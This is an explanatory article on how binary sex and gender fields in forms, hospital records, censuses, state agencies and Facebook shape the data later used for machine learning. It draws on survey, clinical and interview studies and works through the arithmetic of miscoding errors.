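# Gender essentialism in form fields and machine-learning data

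## What a sex or gender field records

A sex or gender field is the part of a form or database that holds a person's answer to a question such as "Sex: M or F". Hospitals, governments, employers and websites routinely collect these answers, and many use a binary field, which accepts only two values. Researchers then reuse the answers as data for machine learning, in which a program derives rules for prediction from many recorded examples. By then, the people handling the data often no longer know what the question meant, and the people who wrote it may never have defined it.

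### From the form to the score

A clinic's registration form has the word "Sex" and two boxes, M and F. A new patient ticks one, and the clinic's software stores the answer as a code. HL7, a body that writes the rules by which health-record systems exchange data, defines the relevant field. Its *AdministrativeGender* (2023) describes the field as the gender of a person "used for administrative purposes", which in practice means things like billing, and allows four codes: male, female, other and unknown. The software therefore records the patient's answer about sex as gender.

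Researchers then copy the code into a dataset. MIMIC, a free collection of hospital records that machine-learning researchers use heavily, has a one-character column named "gender". Its documentation defines the content as "the genotypical sex of the patient", which would mean genetic sex. Hospitals do not run a genetic test on everyone who registers, so the letter almost certainly comes from the front desk. The column cannot be left empty. BCBI's *Dataset Demographics*, a summary from a biomedical informatics group at Brown University, lists 191,984 female and 172,643 male patients in the current version, which together account for all 364,627 people in it, with none recorded as "other" or "unknown".

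A model builder can use such a column as a feature, an input from which the model predicts something else, or as a label, the answer the model has to predict. Automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a person from a face, voice, body or name, uses it as a label. *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022), a critique of medical machine learning, discusses a model that used it as a feature. Marcus and colleagues built the model in 2019 to find patients who might benefit from PrEP, a medicine that reduces the risk of HIV infection. Male sex in the record was one of its six most predictive features, and it identified no cases among "females". Marcus and colleagues could not assess its performance by gender identity because too few transgender patients (people whose gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth) had a new HIV diagnosis. Albert and Delano point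 out that nobody can tell which bodies or experiences an F in the records stood for. A transgender woman, for example, might be recorded as either F or M.

Developers also use the same letter to divide patients into subgroups and report a model's performance on each. Accuracy "for women" is then accuracy over the rows marked F, which can include people who aren't women. Suppose a model is right for 90 percent of 990 cisgender women (women whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth) and for 50 percent of 10 transgender men whose records are also marked F. The accuracy for F is 89.6 percent, and a reader can't tell from the results table that the group includes transgender men.

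### Four answers from one person

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes describes a trans man called Ben in *The Metaphysics of Gender*, and his case is a useful test of the clinic's form.

Sex is a set of bodily and legal characteristics, including chromosomes, hormones, anatomy and the entry on a birth certificate. Ben has some typically female anatomy and has taken testosterone for several years, so his bodily traits are mixed, and his documents could list him as male or female depending on whether he has changed them. Sex assigned at birth is the sex recorded for a newborn, normally based on the genitals; for Ben, that was female. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else, and Ben is a man. Perceived gender is the gender other people take someone to have, and most people who meet Ben think he is male.

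Perceived gender also depends on what the observer can see. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) give the example of a woman named Alex. A stranger might take her for a man from her name and for a woman from her appearance.

Which box Ben should tick depends on how the clinic will use the answer. Invitations to cervical screening should be based on anatomy. The receptionist who calls him in from the waiting room needs to know his gender identity. A researcher studying whether doctors take women's pain less seriously needs to know whether the doctor saw Ben as a man or a woman. Barnes's other example, Ama, is female and identifies as neither a man nor a woman, and people are often unsure which to assume Ama is. Ama is nonbinary, the general term for a gender identity that is not simply man or woman. The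 form has an accurate box for Ama's sex but none for Ama's identity.

Even without considering gender, sex can be hard to record as a single letter. *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the case of Maria Patiño, an athlete who had female genitalia and had always considered herself female. Officials barred her from women's competition after finding that she had XY chromosomes, and she fought the decision and won. The biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling estimated that 1.7 percent of people are intersex, meaning they are born with sex characteristics that do not fit typical definitions of male or female. Albert and Delano give a range of 1.7 to 4 percent and warn that an exact number is hard to reach. The letter is a rough guide even for people with typical bodies, since women before and after menopause are both recorded as F but have different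 estrogen levels.

Some philosophers conclude that sex is a cluster of traits, and that a person needs enough of them, but not all, to be male or female. The philosopher Ásta treats sex as a legal status that authorities confer by recording it, while doctors try to track the bodily traits behind it. On this account, the entry in the official record is part of what makes a person male or female.

Sex-gender conflation, which some authors call slippage, is the use of a sex variable as if it were gender, or the reverse. Albert and Delano found it in a Spanish study of COVID-19 care, which seems to have taken male and female from the demographic field of hospital records and then offered both social explanations, such as women's caregiving duties, and biological ones, such as ovarian hormones. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*,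 use a narrower test, counting a conflation when a field's label and options do not match, as when a field called "gender" has the options male and female. The check is quick, but a field called "sex" with the options male and female will pass even if half the transgender patients in the database have entered their gender identity there.

### Essentialism as a claim and as a belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* distinguishes two kinds of essentialism. Classificatory essentialism is the view that members of a class must have a certain feature, while individual essentialism is the view that a particular thing would stop being that thing without a certain feature. For example, a red car that is painted blue leaves the class of red things but is still the same car. Applied to women, classificatory essentialism is the claim that some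 feature makes all of them women, and feminists have argued for decades over whether any such feature exists.

In 1889 Geddes and Thompson argued that women's metabolism made them passive and uninterested in politics, so giving them political rights was pointless. Feminists adopted the distinction between sex and gender largely to answer arguments of this kind. It let them accept that bodies differ while denying that the differences determine anyone's character or place in society.

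Psychologists use "gender essentialism" to mean an everyday belief, true or not, that gender is inborn, fixed, one of two kinds, and can be read from the body. *Gender essentialism in transgender and cisgender children* (Gülgöz, DeMeules and colleagues, 2019) also includes in its definition the idea that knowing someone's gender tells you much else about them. The experimenters told 246 children aged 3 to 11 about a baby who grows up on an island, for example a girl raised entirely among boys and men, and asked whether she would like dresses, dolls, short hair and football. An answer that followed the baby's sex at birth counted as essentialist. The children gave such answers 65 percent of the time when everyone else on the island was of the other sex. The 97 transgender children in the study did so about as often as the rest, at 64 percent. Gülgöz and colleagues caution that the groups may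 have understood the questions differently. A transgender child may not take "a baby girl" to mean the same thing as other children do.

Skewes, Fine and Haslam (2018), in *Beyond Mars and Venus*, wrote a questionnaire to measure gender essentialism in adults. They asked 1,814 people in Australia and Denmark to rate 25 statements, such as "Differences between boys and girls are fixed at birth", from 1 to 5. People who agreed more strongly were less in favour of equal roles for the sexes and more accepting of discrimination at work, even after the analysis allowed for their politics and support for social hierarchy. A survey like this cannot show that the belief causes the attitudes, but it does show that essentialism comes in degrees and that researchers can measure it by asking people.

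### Three assumptions to look for in a system

Researchers look for gender essentialism in software by examining the assumptions in how people have built or described a system. The usual list of assumptions comes from Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, a study of automatic gender recognition: that gender is binary (there are only two options), immutable (a person cannot change category after the first assignment) and physiological (the category rests on external bodily features). Keyes read the text and graphs of research papers for signs of each one. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019), a paper about software that works out which words in a text refer to the same person, checked whether each of a set of language-processing papers assumed, openly or not, that social gender is binary and that it is immutable. Both reviews found the assumptions to be close to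 the norm.

Albert and Delano use a slightly different trio for medicine, "binary, static, and concordant". "Concordant" means that everyone recorded as F at birth is presumed to be a woman. This trio fits hospital records better because hospitals don't infer gender from faces.

As documented, MIMIC's gender column meets all three of Keyes's conditions. It uses two values, it sits in a table for information that stays the same for a patient's lifetime, and its definition refers to the genes. But patients do change the recorded letter. Albert and Delano suggest that many transgender people did so before records had a separate place for gender identity, to improve their chances of respectful treatment. On physiology, Keyes cites sociologists who found that people judge each other's gender from posture, dress and voice, and afterwards use the body to justify the judgment.

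A field's design does not prove what its designer believes, and the error in Ben's record is the same either way. Albert and Delano suggest that researchers who rely on the sex column may do so because it is nearly always filled in. Similarly, someone who draws up a form with two boxes may have copied last year's form, followed a legal rule, or wanted groups large enough to compare. Conversely, an essentialist who agreed with every statement on the questionnaire by Skewes and colleagues might add a third box because a regulator required one. To show that a designer holds an essentialist belief, one would have to ask the designer or find the reasoning in writing.

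### Three gaps that go by the name "unspecified"

Writers who complain of "unspecified gender" in data may mean any of three problems, and a fix for one does nothing for the others.

When a hospital record has only a "sex" field, Albert and Delano explain, the field could hold sex assigned at birth, an administrative entry for billing, or gender identity, and the mix can vary with local rules on changing one's name. They cite a 2017 study of suicide risk that treated "gender" as a known risk factor but used data from a hospital system that began collecting gender identity only that year. They advise thinking of the field as closer to "family history" than to "age", because somebody reported it under particular circumstances.

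A value can also be missing. In the survey by Skewes and colleagues, 3 of the 921 Australians and 3 of the 893 Danes did not indicate a gender. A missing value differs from "other", which is an answer, and HL7 has separate codes for the two. A column with no gaps can still contain bad data, because a clerk who must enter M or F will enter one even without knowing which is correct.

The third gap occurs when a dataset's publisher does not report its gender mix. If a publisher released a million photographs and reported only the number of images, a buyer could not tell from that count whether women made up half the set or a tenth, even if every picture had a label. MIMIC does not have this gap because its two totals show that it is about 53 percent female, although it is unclear what "female" means in that column.

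### What a form should record

Some people want forms to keep a binary sex field and use it strictly for sex. They argue that bodies matter in medicine and that inequality between the sexes can't be seen without counting each. Jones (2023) writes as a gender-critical feminist, holding that feminism should organise around sex rather than gender identity, and accuses academic feminists of wrongly treating every assertion that sex is materially real as biological determinism. On this view, one can insist on recording who is female and still deny that femininity is inborn. The philosopher Tomas Bogardus argues that all the standard arguments for the sex/gender distinction fail, which, if right, would remove one of the usual reasons for separate fields. Part of the position has biological support. *Recommendations for sex/gender neuroimaging research*, a paper critical of essentialism about behaviour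 and the brain, grants that chromosomes, gonads and genitals are "highly—although not completely" consistent with one another. So two values describe those three traits correctly for most people. It remains open how much a given use depends on the remaining people, or on traits such as hormone levels that the recorded sex tracks less well.

Others would record several variables separately. The main statement of this position is *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), by a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The panel wanted every question to measure what it is supposed to measure, and it favours asking for sex assigned at birth, then current gender. Adding "transgender" to a single male/female list works badly because many transgender people choose male or female; in one study of a two-step question, half of the people it classed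 as transgender had done so. The panel acknowledges that sex assigned at birth doesn't fully describe the body, but finds it useful in health care, partly because it refers to an event rather than an identity. Albert and Delano would add hormone status and an inventory of the patient's organs. Standards bodies have begun to separate some of these variables. HL7's *Gender Harmony* guide treats gender identity as a separate item, and CISMeF's *Recorded sex or gender*, an entry from a catalogue of medical codes, separates the F, M or X on a particular document from the administrative field. Asking more questions makes forms longer, and the National Academies panel concedes that, all else equal, one question would be cheaper and less of a burden.

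The remaining position is that a form should not ask about sex or gender if it has no use for the answer. Albert and Delano tell researchers not to assume either that sex or gender is relevant or that it is irrelevant. People may not want to give this information to institutions they distrust, and a decision-maker who lacks it cannot easily discriminate on it. For that reason, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted what lenders could collect. But an organisation with no gender data also cannot check whether it treats women worse than men. Researchers who want to know then turn to gender imputation, which describes a group by predicting the missing values, for instance from first names. Imputation can misgender people, labelling them as a gender that is not theirs, without ever asking them. Dong and Wang accept it only where there is no other reasonable way to get the data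 or measure the disparity.

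## Surveys of the people who fill in the forms

When a form doesn't fit someone, they can abandon it or tick a box they know is wrong. If the answers are later used to train a model, abandoned forms leave a gap in the data, while false answers look like any others. For *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms* (2021), Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues asked 350 people about this choice.

### Five designs, three settings

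Scheuerman and colleagues recruited adults through public posts on Facebook and Twitter and through online communities, including Facebook groups for transgender people. Of those who finished the survey, 212 were nonbinary and 138 were "binary", meaning cisgender or transgender men and women. The survey randomly assigned each person to imagine one of three situations: filling in a tablet form at a doctor's office, joining a social network that all their friends use, or making a profile on a dating app.

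Everyone then saw five designs. The first offered only male and female. The second added "other", and the third instead added "something else" with a space to write in. The fourth was an empty text box labelled "Gender". The fifth was a list of checkboxes (male, female, two transgender options, nonbinary, intersex, other) where people could tick all that applied. Participants rated each design for inclusiveness, comfort and whether it reflected their gender, then answered yes or no to whether they would fill it in if the service required it. The percentages who answered no were as follows.

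| Design | Doctor, binary | Doctor, nonbinary | Social media, binary | Social media, nonbinary | Dating app, binary | Dating app, nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male / female | 1.85 | 20.63 | 9.68 | 50.75 | 15.09 | 78.05 |
| Male / female / other | 3.70 | 0 | 3.23 | 14.93 | 13.21 | 45.12 |
| Male / female / something else | 1.85 | 3.17 | 9.68 | 17.91 | 9.43 | 28.05 |
| Text box | 0 | 6.35 | 16.13 | 10.45 | 11.32 | 8.54 |
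| Checkboxes | 0 | 1.59 | 12.90 | 10.45 | 3.77 | 9.76 |

In the doctor's office setting, 13 of 63 nonbinary people would have refused the male/female form, compared with one of 54 binary people. In the dating app setting, 64 of 82 nonbinary people would have refused it. Participants were randomly assigned to a setting, so the setting itself probably caused the increase. People can do without a dating app, and strangers may see the answer they give there. One participant worried that a match who found out later that someone was trans might "react violently".

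Adding "other" reduced refusals at the doctor's from 13 to none. Scheuerman and colleagues nevertheless advise against "other" and "something else", because many participants found the words insulting (one called "something else" "dehumanizing"). The table gives little support to that advice for a clinic that only wants patients to complete the form, but a lot for a dating app, where 37 of the 82 nonbinary people still refused the version with "other".

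Participants also picked a best and a worst design. Male/female got the most votes for worst in every setting, with 89 to 96 percent of nonbinary participants' votes and 61 to 77 percent of binary participants' votes. Nonbinary participants preferred the text box in every setting, giving it 49 percent of their votes for best at the doctor's, 52 percent on social media and 61 percent on the dating app. Binary participants also preferred the text box, except on the dating app, where it got 36 percent of their votes and checkboxes got 43 percent.

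### Filling it in anyway

Refusals are easier to see than inaccurate answers. Fifty of the 63 nonbinary people given the imaginary doctor's office scenario said they would fill in the male/female form, so a database would hold an M or an F for each of them. One participant wrote about a website they really wanted to use, "I would just lie about my gender on the form". Another called this forced "self-misgendering".

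Among these participants, then, a binary form drew the most complete answers in medicine, and those answers would also have recorded the most nonbinary people as M or F. A clinic that wants to know a patient's sex can still use the letter if the patient ticked the sex on their birth certificate. But Scheuerman and colleagues do not report which boxes people ticked, and a clinic could not tell from an M or an F how the patient had decided.

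The medical and dating scenarios were hypothetical, so refusing a form had no real consequences. Each person also saw all five designs, so the male/female form may have looked worse beside the alternatives than it would alone. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that people hostile to transgender and nonbinary people mostly stayed away from a survey about gender forms. The binary group does not represent the general public, since 37 of its 138 members were transgender. The survey was in English, and of the participants who gave a country, 84 percent lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Some subgroups were very small. On social media the binary group had 31 people, and their apparent dislike of the text box is based on five refusals. The gap between the two groups over the male/female form is large enough to hold up despite most of these limitations, but the 78 percent figure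 does not predict how many sign-ups a real dating app would lose.

The free-text box, the favourite design, is also the hardest for software to use. When a dating app user wants to meet women, the matching algorithm has to identify women's profiles, but a free-text column may contain "woman", "F", "trans woman" and several misspellings. Someone at the company has to write rules to group those entries, so users are still sorted into categories, but can't see them. One participant predicted that a text box "could make matching impossible", while another was pleased that it "interferes with unnecessary data collection in a way I enjoy". Where matching is necessary, Scheuerman and colleagues suggest checkboxes with better wording, such as "Woman / Female (Cis or Trans)", and a separate question about being transgender only if the service needs the answer.

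The Gender Census (2026), a volunteer-run web survey for people who do not fit solely into "woman" or "man", offered 18 identity terms plus options for "none" and "questioning", followed by ten blank boxes. It received 55,795 usable responses. Participants were self-selected, so the survey can't show how common any term is, but a developer could use it to find out which words people are likely to type into a gender field.

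### Nine records from Chicago

Sometimes a clerk or a program also enters the wrong value. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* (Thompson, Kronk and colleagues, 2021) examines Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, a hospital with a strong reputation for treating LGBTQ patients. Its records have separate fields for legal sex (copied from an insurance card or driver's licence), sex assigned at birth and gender identity, which is roughly what critics of the binary field ask for.

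Thompson and colleagues studied all 49,314 patients aged 12 or over who had an unplanned hospital visit in 2020. Staff can skip the gender identity field, and it was empty for 76 percent of patients. Of the 11,943 patients with an entry, 100 (0.84 percent) had data indicating that they were transgender or nonbinary. Surveys put the figure for adults in Chicago at about 0.5 percent. The hospital's figure may be high because some entries came from clinicians known for transgender care or from patients who chose to fill in the field themselves.

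Nine records had combinations that could not be read as either cisgender or transgender. The researchers reviewed the charts by hand and concluded that six patients were cisgender and three were transgender. Four of the nine were recorded as legally female, assigned male at birth, and male in identity. Of these four, one was transfeminine, one was a cisgender man with F entered as his legal sex, and two were cisgender women with M entered as their sex assigned at birth and gender identity. One of the women had her husband's first name listed as her preferred name and took a medicine that transgender women also use. Thompson and colleagues suggest that staff may have read this as a sign that she was transgender and recoded her.

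The researchers noticed these nine because the combinations made no sense, but a data-entry error can also produce a plausible combination. If a clerk enters M as the gender identity of a cisgender woman whose other two fields are F, her record looks like a transgender man's. To look for such cases, Thompson and colleagues checked ten of the 100 records, chosen at random. Five had supporting evidence, such as a testosterone prescription, and four had no evidence either way. Someone had since changed the tenth to cisgender female, which fitted the patient's medical history. Ten records are too few for a useful estimate of the error rate, which could be close to zero or above 40 percent.

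Errors also occur in the other direction. One patient, whom the researchers call Doe, is recorded as male in all three fields and as "he" throughout the chart, but has had male-to-female surgery and takes estrogen. Thompson and colleagues counted Doe as cisgender because that seemed to be how Doe wanted to be recognised at the hospital. The hospital's report also listed 41 patients whose *sexual orientation* was "transgender" or "neither exclusively man nor woman". The researchers checked four of these charts and traced the entries to gender data from an older part of the record, which the reporting software had apparently put in the wrong column.

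### Why a few slips matter so much

If a database covers 10,000 patients, 50 of them transgender, and staff enter the wrong gender for one patient in 200, the errors will make about 50 of the 9,950 cisgender patients appear transgender. The same error rate will hide an average of 0.25 of the 50 transgender patients. The database will therefore list about 100 patients as transgender, about half of whom are cisgender.

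In general, if *t* is the true share of transgender people and *e* is the error rate, the share of apparently transgender records that are false is

*e*(1 − *t*) / [*e*(1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *e*)].

When *e* equals *t*, this share is exactly one half. With *t* still at 0.5 percent and an error rate of one in 1,000, it is about a sixth. The cisgender group barely changes in either case, so a check of overall accuracy will show that the field is more than 99 percent correct.

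False records also make differences between the groups look smaller. At Rush, 22 percent of the transgender and nonbinary patients smoked, compared with 10 percent of the cisgender patients. If 22 percent were the true rate, but half the patients recorded as transgender or nonbinary were miscoded cisgender patients, the recorded rate would drop to 16 percent.

### The 2021 census of England and Wales

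The same arithmetic is behind a public dispute over the 2021 census in England and Wales. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census, asked everyone aged 16 or over a voluntary question: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at ..." Those who ticked "No" could write in their gender. In January 2023 ONS reported that 262,112 people, or 0.54 percent, had a gender identity different from their sex registered at birth.

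The Oxford sociologist Michael Biggs found the results implausible. *Flawed census question leads to inaccurate data on gender identity*, the University of Oxford's summary of his 2024 article, attributes them to confusion over the question, which led a substantial number of people to declare a different gender by mistake. Biggs adds in *Counting transgender people in Britain* that the results contradict data on referrals to gender clinics and on signatures to a pro-transgender petition.

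The best evidence for this is about language. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of official figures, reported in its *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) that people whose main language was not English (or Welsh, in Wales) made up 10 percent of the population but 29 percent of those counted as transgender. The regulator's tables allow a rough estimate of how many people misread the question. Among adults whose main language was English, 0.42 percent were counted as transgender. Among the 4.66 million others, 1.64 percent were, or about 76,000 people. At the English speakers' rate there would have been about 20,000, so perhaps 57,000 of the 262,000 people counted as transgender had misread the question. A mistake by about one in 80 people in that group would be enough to produce this difference. Without them, the national figure falls to 0.42 percent.

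The estimate could be too high or too low, because some English speakers must have misread the question too and some of the gap may be real. In Scotland, where the 2022 census used a different question, people with another main language who spoke English well were also more likely than English speakers to say they were trans (0.65 percent against 0.43 percent).

Scotland's census asked, "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" The question came directly after the one on sex, with a short definition of "trans" and examples of what to write. Of those who ticked "Yes", 16 percent gave no usable description, compared with 45 percent of the people counted as transgender in England and Wales. ONS had suggested harmless reasons for the blanks: people with little English might not know how to describe their identity, or might just want to write less. The same reasons should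 apply in Scotland, so they probably don't fully explain the blanks in England and Wales. But the wordings weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the two populations could explain some of the gap.

Critics have also used the write-in answers. Sex Matters, a campaign group with Biggs on its board, argues in *The ONS should admit its gender-identity question failed* that only 3,335 of the people ONS classed as trans men used a term such as "transgender man" and that most people simply wrote "male" or "female". That is weaker evidence, since the National Academies panel found that many transgender people answer that way.

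In September 2024 ONS asked for the gender identity figures to lose their status as accredited official statistics, and OSR agreed. The regulator concluded that the question had not worked as intended, but that a national figure of about 1 in 200 was unlikely to mislead, since it is close to Scotland's 0.44 percent. It would not say the same for some of the detailed breakdowns, including those for areas where more people had misunderstood the question. It found no evidence that interest groups had captured ONS, but criticised the office for being defensive. ONS (2025) now presents the figures as a broad indication and has less confidence in the breakdowns.

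Testing before the census looked mainly at whether people would object to the question. The National Academies panel reports that when ONS tried a version with the word "transgender" in it, 5 percent left it blank, against 1 percent for a version without the word, and fewer people found it acceptable. ONS chose a wording that avoided the term. The difference did not appear in the censuses, where 6.00 percent did not answer in England and Wales and 5.92 percent did not answer in Scotland. A 2019 rehearsal included about 300,000 households, some of them in areas where many people's main language was not English. OSR noted in an earlier report that some respondents found the question difficult, but fewer than expected left it blank. People who misunderstand a question often answer it anyway, so a low blank rate does not show that they understood it.

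Gregory (2026), in *A chance to shape Census 2031*, writes that ONS has made no final decision on the next questionnaire. ONS plans to test its methods on 220,000 households in March 2027.

### Two plain questions, and a third answer

The alternative is the two-step question, which asks for sex assigned at birth and then for current gender, leaving the analyst to compare the answers. A cisgender woman with little English only has to tick "female" twice, whereas England's census question required her to compare two abstract concepts and say whether they matched. Canada used a two-step question in its 2021 census and counted 0.33 percent of people as transgender or nonbinary.

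Most of the National Academies panel's evidence on the two-question design is reassuring. In the 2020 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, only 0.3 percent of people left either question unanswered. In a randomised trial at clinics in the American Midwest, 3 percent of middle-aged and older patients reported discomfort with questions on sexual orientation and gender identity, the same share as for other questions. One clinical study identified nearly twice the proportion of transgender men and women when it asked two questions instead of a single one that made people choose whether to call themselves transgender.

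In the General Social Survey, 99.4 percent of people gave the same answer about their sex assigned at birth in 2018 and 2020. That answer should almost never change, so about 6 people in 1,000 probably got it wrong at least once. The survey found 5 transgender people in 1,000 in 2018 and 7 in 2020. Not every error creates a false transgender record, because someone in a hurry may also tick the wrong box for current gender. But the error rate is about as large as the group, and at that rate half the people recorded as transgender can be errors.

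Some surveys therefore add a confirmation question, which repeats the two answers to anyone whose answers differ and invites a correction. The panel suggests it for computerised surveys, but notes that it puts an extra burden on transgender people and misses errors among people whose answers match. It also can't catch errors introduced after people respond. In the Household Pulse Survey, the US Census Bureau fills in missing answers about sex assigned at birth with estimates. Analysts have to remove these cases before counting transgender people. Otherwise they count far too many, because a wrong estimate can make a cisgender person look transgender.

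There is less evidence on offering a third answer. Survey designers feared that options beyond male and female would offend people and make them abandon the questionnaire, so many put the questions near the end. The General Social Survey moved them to the middle in 2020, and the share of people who skipped them fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. Canada's 2019 trial offered male, female and a write-in space for gender. Online, only 0.10 percent of gender answers were missing or invalid, but on paper 8 percent of people left the gender question blank, most of them over 70.

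It is harder to establish who picks the third answer. In the 2021 Household Pulse Survey, 1.1 percent of people chose the leftover option (something like "none of these"), nearly three times the share classified as transgender. In the Canadian trial, only 0.07 percent gave a nonbinary identity. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the Pulse sample does not represent the whole country, but it would be rash to count everyone who chose the leftover option as nonbinary. Some may have disliked the question, misread it or clicked the wrong box.

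In 2022 the panel left a "nonbinary" option off its recommended question because it knew of no published test of listing one in general surveys of adults. Australia's August 2026 census included the option in a voluntary question on gender for people aged 16 and over. *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* (Mcguirk, 2026) lists the answers as man, woman, nonbinary, another term, or "prefer not to answer".

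## How agencies and platforms choose the options

For *Opening the Gender Box*, the law professor Waldman (2024) asked the officials who design forms for American states why they chose the sex and gender options they did. He sent 138 public records requests to health, labour and motor vehicle departments in 45 states and the District of Columbia, and interviewed 76 civil servants, 44 by telephone and the rest by email. American laws often require an agency to collect sex or gender but rarely specify the question or the answers, so the staff who draw up the form choose them.

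### Old forms and bought software

Waldman calls the pressures on these staff "competing yet mostly inertial", meaning that some favour change but most favour keeping the existing form. A South Carolina official had "no idea why" the state's report on swimming pool injuries had a gender question, and assumed that nobody had reconsidered it since the first version. A worker at New Jersey's motor vehicle agency said of old forms, "we just use them and change the date". In Tennessee, a new administrator who licensed health workers at first found it odd to ask X-ray technicians their sex, but colleagues changed the administrator's mind, partly by pointing to background checks.

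Approval procedures also slow changes to forms. A New York labour official described a committee of experts, months of review and several rounds of comments. In North Dakota, by contrast, a physician asked how to improve the questions on forms for sexually transmitted infections and "was told to just do it". At least four forms there now ask separately about sex assigned at birth and current gender identity, apparently because the physician cared about the issue and didn't need anyone's approval.

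Agencies also copy from one another. Many states adopt sample reporting forms from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention without changes. The HIV form has separate questions on sex assigned at birth and gender identity, while most of the other disease forms have only "sex". A researcher who pooled the records could identify transgender people among the HIV cases but hardly anywhere else. A model trained on those records might learn to associate being transgender with HIV simply because most of the other forms lack a gender identity question.

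Sometimes software limits the options. Staff revising the paper forms for Utah's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, briefly discussed changing the gender question, but the system the state had bought under a $187 million contract accepted only two values. Wyoming's Medicaid forms have two options for the same reason. Iowa's public health department agreed to share data with a university studying fairness in addiction treatment, but its reporting system had only ever stored two values for gender, so the researchers could not get more detailed data.

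The test of essentialism described earlier was to ask the designer, and Waldman's interviews come close to doing that. Three interviewees were openly hostile to outside experts on gender, and one dismissed such things as "woke stuff". Far more thought expertise was unnecessary because everyone knows what sex is. One did not see why anyone would need "an expert to tell me what sex is". Waldman counts this attitude among the inertial pressures, but it is also close to the essentialist belief itself, held so firmly that it doesn't feel like a belief to the people who hold it.

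The study can't show how many forms each pressure explains. The interviews may understate hostility, because some officials would rather tell a law professor that they followed habit than that they disliked transgender people. But the documents and software limits, which don't depend on officials' candour, fit the account of inertia well.

Officials also gave practical reasons for offering two options. They said that a civil rights office needs sex data to enforce laws against discrimination, that doctors fill in longer forms less reliably, and that annual reports have to make sense to the public. An Iowa official wondered whether it helped anyone to read that "0.001 percent of the population of asthmatics is transgender". The number was rhetorical. If asthmatics were transgender at the rate surveys find among adults, about 1 in 200, the share would be some 500 times larger, although in a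 small county that might still mean a handful of identifiable patients.

### A workers' compensation claim in Colorado

People do not always choose the gender marker in their own records. Waldman (2023), in *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State*, describes Toby P. (a pseudonym), a transgender man in Colorado. After Toby was badly hurt at work, his employer filled in the state's injury report and ticked "Female", which matched his personnel file and his sex assigned at birth. Colorado runs such claims through an automated fraud check that compares them with information pooled from other state databases. Those databases listed Toby as male, and the system denied his claim. After seven months, 25 phone calls and 16 refiled forms, he still had no compensation.

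The explanation for the denial comes from Toby, whom Waldman interviewed in 2022, and one case can't show how often this happens. But the mechanism is plausible. A third box would not have prevented the denial, because Toby is a man and "male" would have suited him. The program compared a field that held sex assigned at birth with fields that held something else, as if they all recorded the same thing. Colorado could avoid the error by leaving sex out of the comparison, since a name, a date of birth and an identity number already distinguish most claimants.

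An agency might later train a fraud model on its old decisions. If it labelled every denied claim as suspected fraud, a mismatch between sex fields would predict that label very well, because the earlier rule had denied claims with that mismatch. The model would then repeat the rule without anyone coding it explicitly.

Waldman argues that the law encourages this. States sign agreements to share data, which is easiest to combine when every agency uses the same two codes. An agency that adds a third value has to convert it back to one of those codes before it can take part. Officials do need comparable data, but meeting that need by default means that the least detailed form sets the standard for the rest.

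### Facebook's 56 labels

In February 2014 Facebook let users replace "male" or "female" on their profiles with one or more of 56 other terms, such as "agender" or "genderqueer", but the gender it stored in its database depended on the pronoun they picked. Bivens, a communication scholar, reports this in *Programming violence under a progressive surface* (2016), after querying the database through a tool that Facebook offered to developers. The query returned "female" for someone who had chosen "gender questioning" and "she", and no gender for someone who had chosen "they".

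Facebook's original 2004 profile had an optional gender field, so its database needed three values: 1 for female, 2 for male and 0 for undefined. The longer list of gender labels Facebook added later changed what friends could see but not these codes. New users still had to choose male or female on the sign-up page before they could use the list. By February 2015 Facebook had replaced the list with a free-text box for users of American English, but the sign-up page still had only two options when Bivens wrote.

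Bivens attributes the design to advertisers, who want gender data in two groups, and notes that Facebook's 2012 share prospectus stressed its users' "authentic identity", though that evidence is circumstantial. Facebook's engineers may also have kept the three codes because many other programs already read that field and a new value could have broken them, much as Utah's software did not allow for a third answer. Either way, advertisers kept the two categories. In 2026, *Basic Targeting*, the documentation for programmers who place ads with Facebook's parent company, Meta, still listed two genders to target, with everyone as the default. Google's *Gender* (2024) lists male, female and "unknown" for its advertising.

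A researcher who trained a model on data like Facebook's would count some nonbinary people as women, some as men and some as missing. The missing group would include everyone who asked to be called "they", so it would not be a random sample. Deleting rows with gaps, a common way of cleaning data, would remove all of them. The advertising documentation also uses 1 for male and 2 for female, the reverse of the codes Bivens reported for the database, so an analyst who joined the two sources without checking would swap the men and the women.

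Bivens notes that a company that records gender in detail also becomes better at tracking people who already face discrimination and violence. Recording a genderqueer user as "female" is inaccurate, but it doesn't reveal to an employer or the police that the user is genderqueer.

### A template for federal websites

The US government publishes the U.S. Web Design System, a set of ready-made parts that federal agencies use to build their websites. In November 2022 it added a pattern for questions on gender identity and sex, with advice on wording and code to copy. Staff who would have copied last year's form can copy this pattern instead. Because the pattern is easy to copy, changes to it can also spread quickly.

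On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that defines sex as an "immutable biological classification" as either male or female and instructs federal agencies to use the word "sex" rather than "gender" when they apply sex-based distinctions. The order's definition includes all three assumptions that Keyes looked for in software. The change log for the web pattern dates the rewrite to 11 February 2025 and cites the order as the reason.

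| | Pattern before the change | Pattern since 11 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity question | Text box, with a checkbox for people who prefer not to answer | Removed |
| Label on the sex question | "Sex listed at birth" or "Legal sex" | "Sex" |
| Answers to the sex question | Male, Female, X | Male, Female |
| "Prefer not to answer" on the sex question | Advised against | Advised against |

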